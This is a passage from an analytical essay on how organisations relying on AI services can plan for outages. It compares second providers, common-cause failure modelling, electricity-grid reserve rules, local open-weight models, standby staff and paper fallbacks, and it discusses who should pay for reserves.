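Few companies know *p* for a rare disaster, but they can work out how rare it would have to be for the reserve to be a waste of money. The lost G-Drive would have fitted on 43 hard drives. If each drive cost $1,000 and lasted five years, a copy would have cost $8,600 a year. If each of the 191,000 officials lost one hour of work, worth $20, the loss was $3.8 million. The copy was therefore worth making if such a loss happens at least once in about 440 years. A backup service at ten times the price would pay for itself if the loss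 came at least once in about 44 years.

Running whole systems at a second site is harder to justify. South Korea has budgeted 306 billion won to protect 134 of the Daejeon systems. Spread over ten years and ignoring running costs, this spending is worthwhile if it prevents a loss as large as the fire's (351 billion won) about once every 11 years. The agency had major failures in 2023 and 2025, but only the fire is known to have cost that much.

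The rule also assumes that each missing server does the same harm. When a hundred hospitals lose their records on the same day, the hundredth loss does more harm than the first, because patients have nowhere else to go. Both *L* and the reserve should then be higher.

In laboratory experiments, people choosing how much capacity to keep tend to stay too close to average demand and to follow the most recent demand. A manager who does the same will keep too little spare capacity for rare emergencies and cut it further after a few quiet years.

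### What a second provider is worth

The obvious reserve for a company that depends on an AI service is an account with a competing provider. Suppose each provider is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, which is slightly more than Claude's larger incidents would total in a year at their summer 2026 rate. If the two fail independently, both are down at the same time 1% of 1% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year.

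Engineers learned to distrust this kind of calculation when they designed backup systems for nuclear plants. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the nuclear industry led the work on failures with a shared cause, and the first guideline on modelling them appeared in a 1975 American reactor safety study. The simplest method is the beta-factor model. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat describe it as the de facto choice because the international safety standard IEC 61508 includes it.

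The model splits each provider's downtime, *U*, into two parts. A share *β* comes from causes that hit both providers, and the rest is independent. Both providers are then down for this fraction of the time:

*βU* + ((1 − *β*)*U*)²

If a tenth of outages are shared, the first term is 0.1% of the year, or 8.8 hours, and the second adds 43 minutes. The total is about 9.5 hours, nearly 11 times the estimate for independent failures. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method*, a software company's guide, gives a similar example with two disks that store the same data. The estimated chance of losing both within a year is 0.0003 if the engineer ignores shared causes and 0.0016 if 8% of failures are shared.

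The next table adds a third provider and assumes that a shared cause of failure disables every provider at once. PTC's software manual *Beta Factor Model* gives this as the model's basic assumption.

| Share of outages with a common cause | Two providers both down | Three providers all down |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 minutes a year | 32 seconds |
| 2% | 2.6 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 10% | 9.5 hours | 8.8 hours |
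| 30% | 26.7 hours | 26.3 hours |

When a tenth of outages are shared, adding a third provider saves only about 43 minutes of downtime a year. A different kind of backup would save far more. If it worked 19 times out of 20 and its failures had no causes in common with the two providers' outages, the company would be without service for about half an hour a year.

*β* matters little to a company that loses money steadily during outages. A second provider saves it 87 hours of downtime a year if failures are independent and 78 if a tenth are shared. At a loss of $500 an hour, saving 78 hours is worth $39,000 a year, which would probably pay for the extra engineering. The 9.5 hours of downtime that remain when a tenth of failures are shared matter much more to an ambulance service.

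Nobody has published a good estimate of *β* for AI companies. If two providers each had a three-hour failure every fortnight and shared one of their 26 failures a year, *β* would be about 4% and both would be down at the same time for a little under four hours a year. Claude and Grok may have had one shared failure in September 2026, but one probable case is weak evidence of the long-run rate.

The model also assumes that switching always works and that the second provider has enough capacity. If the switch fails one time in ten, the company loses 8.8 hours a year from this alone, the same as with a *β* of 0.1. Regular tests can make the switch more reliable, but a test on a quiet day can't show whether the second provider could also take everyone else's customers.

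### How the electricity industry does it

Electricity companies have a harder version of the same problem, because a heatwave or cold spell raises most customers' demand at once. They plan for it with a reserve margin, the percentage by which their capacity exceeds forecast peak demand. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets and enforces standards for the grids of the continental United States, Canada and part of Mexico. Most planners it covers outside the west set their margins so that supply falls short on about one day in ten years, according to NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026). This requires a margin of 18.6–26.3% for PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, and 13.75% for most of Texas. Where an area has set no margin, NERC generally assumes 15%.

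In the opening example, the pool of 1,070 units runs short on 1% of days, or three or four days a year. To run short on only one day in ten years, it would need about 1,104 units if its users' demands were unrelated, but about 1,737 if their correlation were 0.5, which is more than the 1,699 units its users would hold separately. A tenfold or greater improvement in reliability therefore takes little extra capacity if demands are unrelated. The assumed correlation affects the capacity needed much more than the strictness of the target does.

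Demand is also hard to forecast. NERC found that 13 of 23 areas risk running short of power over the next ten years, partly because data centres are adding demand faster than companies can build power plants and lines. Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026) argue in *Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* that the risk may be smaller, because forecasts can overestimate demand and the assessment gives too little weight to likely new plants and to power from neighbouring regions. An AI company's demand is probably harder to predict than a power company's, so a fixed margin of spare capacity could be far too large or too small within a year.

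NERC warns that reserve margins are no longer a sufficient measure in most areas, since a solar farm that counts towards capacity at noon supplies nothing at night. It wants planners to consider how large a shortage would be and how long it would last. An AI provider's target could likewise include the number of requests it turns away and the length of its outages.

Grid operators keep a separate reserve for sudden failures. NERC's *Disturbance Control Standard* requires them to identify their most severe single contingency, usually the loss of the largest power plant or line, review it every year, and have at least enough reserve available to cover it. After a large loss, NERC's *Disturbance Control Performance* (2015) gives them 15 minutes to restore the balance between supply and demand. They must then rebuild the reserve. Neighbouring operators may share a reserve so that each doesn't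 have to cover its largest plant alone.

For an AI company, the equivalent rule would be to survive the loss of its largest data centre. A company with 100 units of capacity spread equally across ten data centres can promise its customers 90 units and still deliver them if one burns down. If one site holds 40 units, it can promise only 60. The rule would therefore make a company that builds one enormous site bear the risk itself, by leaving more of its capacity unsold. The company would also need to know how much of its service depends on a site it rents, as Anthropic's may on Memphis.

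The war in the Gulf would have exceeded the rule's limit. Grid operators don't have to meet the recovery requirement if they lose several plants at once and the combined loss is greater than their largest single contingency. NERC's *BAL-002-2 Background Document* (2015) acknowledges that such events, "although unlikely, do occur", and leaves them to other standards. When they happen, operators cut off some customers in turn to keep the rest supplied. AI companies could do the same, but they would need a list of whom to cut off last.

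Electricity is also easier to share than AI computing capacity. Power from any plant will run any kettle, but a rival's data centre can run Claude only if Anthropic has installed it there and the machines have enough memory.

### A model on one's own hardware

A company can avoid the provider by keeping a model on its own computer. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have made this much more practical. Gillin (2026) reports in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* that their share of the traffic through one popular gateway, run by the software company Vercel, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Most of that use, however, runs on rented servers.

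The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The real gap may be wider, since *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Still, a backup that performs like last spring's best model would be good enough for much office work.

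The largest open models need equipment that few offices have, but smaller ones have improved quickly. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, released in August 2026, has 27 billion parameters. *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026) reports that it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on the index, which combines several tests, and came within a point of open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. The index has since become harder, and the model now scores 20, against a median of 11 for comparable models (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.8 27B*).

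Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* reports that the model takes up about 17 gigabytes when its parameters are compressed to four bits each. That fits on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory, leaving about 7 for the text the model is working on. *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini* (Faisal, 2026) describes a competing model of similar size that runs on a Mac with 32 gigabytes of memory and also scores 20 on the index.

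Much larger models can run on one graphics card too, if the computer has a lot of ordinary memory. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) reports that the developer Axel Labs ran a model with 748 billion parameters this way. Ordinary memory is much slower than the card's own memory, and the data-centre boom has made it expensive.

Small models know fewer facts and are more likely to make them up. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (April 2026) reported that Qwen3.5 27B, an earlier version, matched GPT-5 overall but scored −42 to GPT-5's −10 on a test of factual knowledge that deducts marks for wrong answers. A clinic could reduce this problem by giving the model the relevant documents with each question, so it relies less on memory.

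Alex Ellis, who runs a small software company, found that a professional graphics card paid for itself in two or three months. But he still wouldn't leave his local Qwen model unsupervised, because it sometimes got stuck in endless loops or invented things (Ellis 2026, *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*). These faults were most common when he compressed the model to fit a consumer card. He wrote this two months before Qwen3.8 came out.

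One card also can't do much work. Artificial Analysis measured Qwen3.8 27B at 64 tokens (word-fragments) a second on rented servers. If a card at home ran at that speed and each answer took 2,000 tokens, including the model's hidden reasoning, it could write about 115 answers an hour one at a time. That could keep a clinic running, but it wouldn't replace Klarna's assistant, which did the work of 700 people. Cards can usually write more answers an hour by working on several at once.

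The main advantage of a local model is that it needs electricity but no internet connection, and the supplier cannot withdraw it or change it without notice. The company has to download it beforehand, because the usual source, the website Hugging Face, might be unreachable or overloaded in an emergency. It also has to check that the model still works with its current software. If most companies chose the same small model, they would all be exposed to its mistakes, but an outage at one company would not affect the others.

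Renting an open model is a useful compromise. Artificial Analysis lists ten companies that offer Qwen3.8 27B, so a customer can change supplier without changing model or rewriting its prompts. Services such as OpenRouter, which connects customers to dozens of providers through one interface, make switching easier, but their customers then depend on the service as well as the provider.

### Staff and paper

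Keeping people idle in case the AI fails is expensive. The hypothetical help desk described earlier needed 100 agents without AI and kept 34. Paying the other 66 to wait would cost $3.3 million a year at $50,000 each. If they moved to other jobs in the company and spent one day a month back on the help desk, that would take about 5% of their time, or $2,500 each a year. The net cost would be lower because they would be answering real customers that day. The practice would also slow the loss of skill that some of the studies found.

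Whether $2,500 is worth paying depends on what other backup the company has. Suppose the desk is open for eight hours every day, so a third of outages fall in working hours. With one AI provider that is down 1% of the time, each returning agent would be useful for 29 hours a year, and the arrangement pays for itself if an hour of their work is worth more than $86. If the company also has a second provider and a tenth of outages are shared, each agent is useful for only about three hours a year, and the break-even value rises to about $790 an hour.

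That calculation makes trained staff look like a poor investment, but it leaves out very long outages. If something like the Daejeon fire put both providers out of action for 95 days once in 50 years, it would add an average of 46 hours of outage a year and lower the break-even figure to about $136. A single rare event can affect the result more than all the ordinary outages, and nobody can estimate its effect well.

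Paper procedures cost almost nothing and work in a power cut, but they are slow and give access only to what someone has already printed, so they could not replace South Korea's central registers after the fire. A clinic can partly solve the access problem by printing the next day's appointments and medication lists every evening.

### Comparing the options

| Option | Yearly cost | Time to take over | Does it fail with the main provider? | Main weakness |
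|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second provider | Small for the account, more for engineering and tests | Seconds to minutes if the switch already exists | Sometimes | May have no room |
| Reserved capacity | High, since the customer pays all year | None | Yes | Protects only against other customers' surges |
| Local model | About $800 per card over three years, plus a computer and upkeep | Minutes | Rarely | Weaker answers and few of them |
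| Trained staff in other jobs | Up to $2,500 each | Minutes to hours | No | Too few people for a large service |
| Paper | Very low | Minutes | No | Slow, with no live records |

The card's price dates from August 2025, when Epoch AI put a top gaming card at under $2,500. Such a card could then run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Chips have since become more expensive, but the models that run on them have improved. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices fell for any earlier transformative technology. A local backup that is too expensive this year may therefore be affordable next year.

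Waiting until a crisis to buy capacity is a worse plan for AI than it was for video calls. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that demand for AI output was growing much faster than supply. A company that needs a lot of AI in an emergency would have to reserve capacity beforehand, probably with a second provider so that it is also protected if the first fails.

For most small companies, a second provider and a few printed pages are probably enough. A hospital or an emergency call centre should also have a fallback that needs no outside AI service. For most of its work, that fallback has to be trained people, though a local model can help them get through more of it.

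### Who could pay

Users now pay for most reserves, which works well for their own losses but doesn't account for losses to other people who depend on them. New York's electricity market is one example of how to make a whole group pay. Companies that sell power there have to buy capacity equal to their customers' peak demand plus a margin (24.4% for 2025–26), and they can pass the cost on in their prices. A similar rule for AI would apply to software companies that build products on someone else's model. A firm selling dispatch software to ambulance services would have to reserve capacity for its busiest hour plus a margin, and the ambulance services would not need to negotiate with an AI company themselves.

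Suppliers are better placed than customers to pay for protection against the loss of a data centre, since only suppliers know what runs where. They have too little reason to do so if an outage costs them only their fees. A supplier that refunds $100 when its customer loses $2,000 would count only a twentieth of the loss when using the newsvendor rule to choose its capacity. Full liability would correct this, but a single major outage could then bankrupt a supplier that many people need, so it seems safer to require suppliers to keep enough spare capacity to survive the loss of their largest site.

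Insurers could encourage companies to test their fallback by charging less to those that do. But insurance also relies on pooling, which fails when many companies have losses at once. Suppose 100 companies each have a 1% chance every year of an outage that costs $1 million. If the outages are unrelated, an insurer with $4 million can pay every claim in more than 99% of years. If the outages all come from one shared AI provider, average yearly claims are the same, but the insurer needs $100 million in the year the provider fails. It would have to charge far more or exclude widespread outages, which are the ones that most need cover. Insurance also pays only after an outage, so it can't keep emergency calls answered during one.

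That leaves the state to pay for reserves that mainly benefit the public, such as trained dispatchers and backup for hospitals. States have sometimes neglected such reserves. South Korea left its backup centre unfinished for 17 years, and its police still lacked money for disaster recovery a year after the fire. A levy on AI and cloud suppliers, set aside for this purpose, would be harder to cut than an ordinary budget line. The EU already charges suppliers for the cost of supervising them, though supervision costs far less than spare capacity would.

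### The case against more redundancy

Spare capacity uses money that could be spent on something else. In the first table, going from 40 spare servers to 50 costs $1,000 a year and prevents only about $700 of losses, even counting losses to other people. A rule written after a disaster may well require more than 50.

Redundancy also adds parts that can fail. Amazon's October 2025 outage began when backup copies of one program conflicted with each other, and automatic failover later made it worse. A company with two AI providers has to test every change twice, and a small company may not do either test properly.

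Heavy requirements could also increase concentration. A large supplier can spread the cost of a second site over millions of customers, while a new competitor cannot. If the rules drove small suppliers out of the market, more people would depend on the few that remained.

The most serious objection is that rules might delay services that save lives. In the colonoscopy trials, AI helped doctors find an adenoma in about eight more patients per 100, or 80 more a year in a clinic that does 1,000 examinations. If the AI is down 1% of the time, it is unavailable for ten of those examinations, and the clinic loses less than one of the 80 extra detections. A perfect backup would therefore need about a century to make up for a one-year delay in introducing the AI. Even if the doctors' unaided detection rate had fallen by six points, as in the Polish clinics, it would take more than 50 years. The same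 objection applies to Waymo's cars, which seem to be much safer than human drivers.

This argument is strong when the old method remains, but much weaker when AI has replaced it. The clinic still has its doctors and cameras, so an outage returns it roughly to where it was before. If a hospital had dismissed its radiologists and relied on AI to read every scan, an outage would leave the scans unread. A requirement for a tested fallback could therefore apply only when an organisation gives up the old method, leaving it free to add AI before then. The organisation would bear the cost when it starts to save money on staff or equipment, and some of that saving could pay for the reserve.
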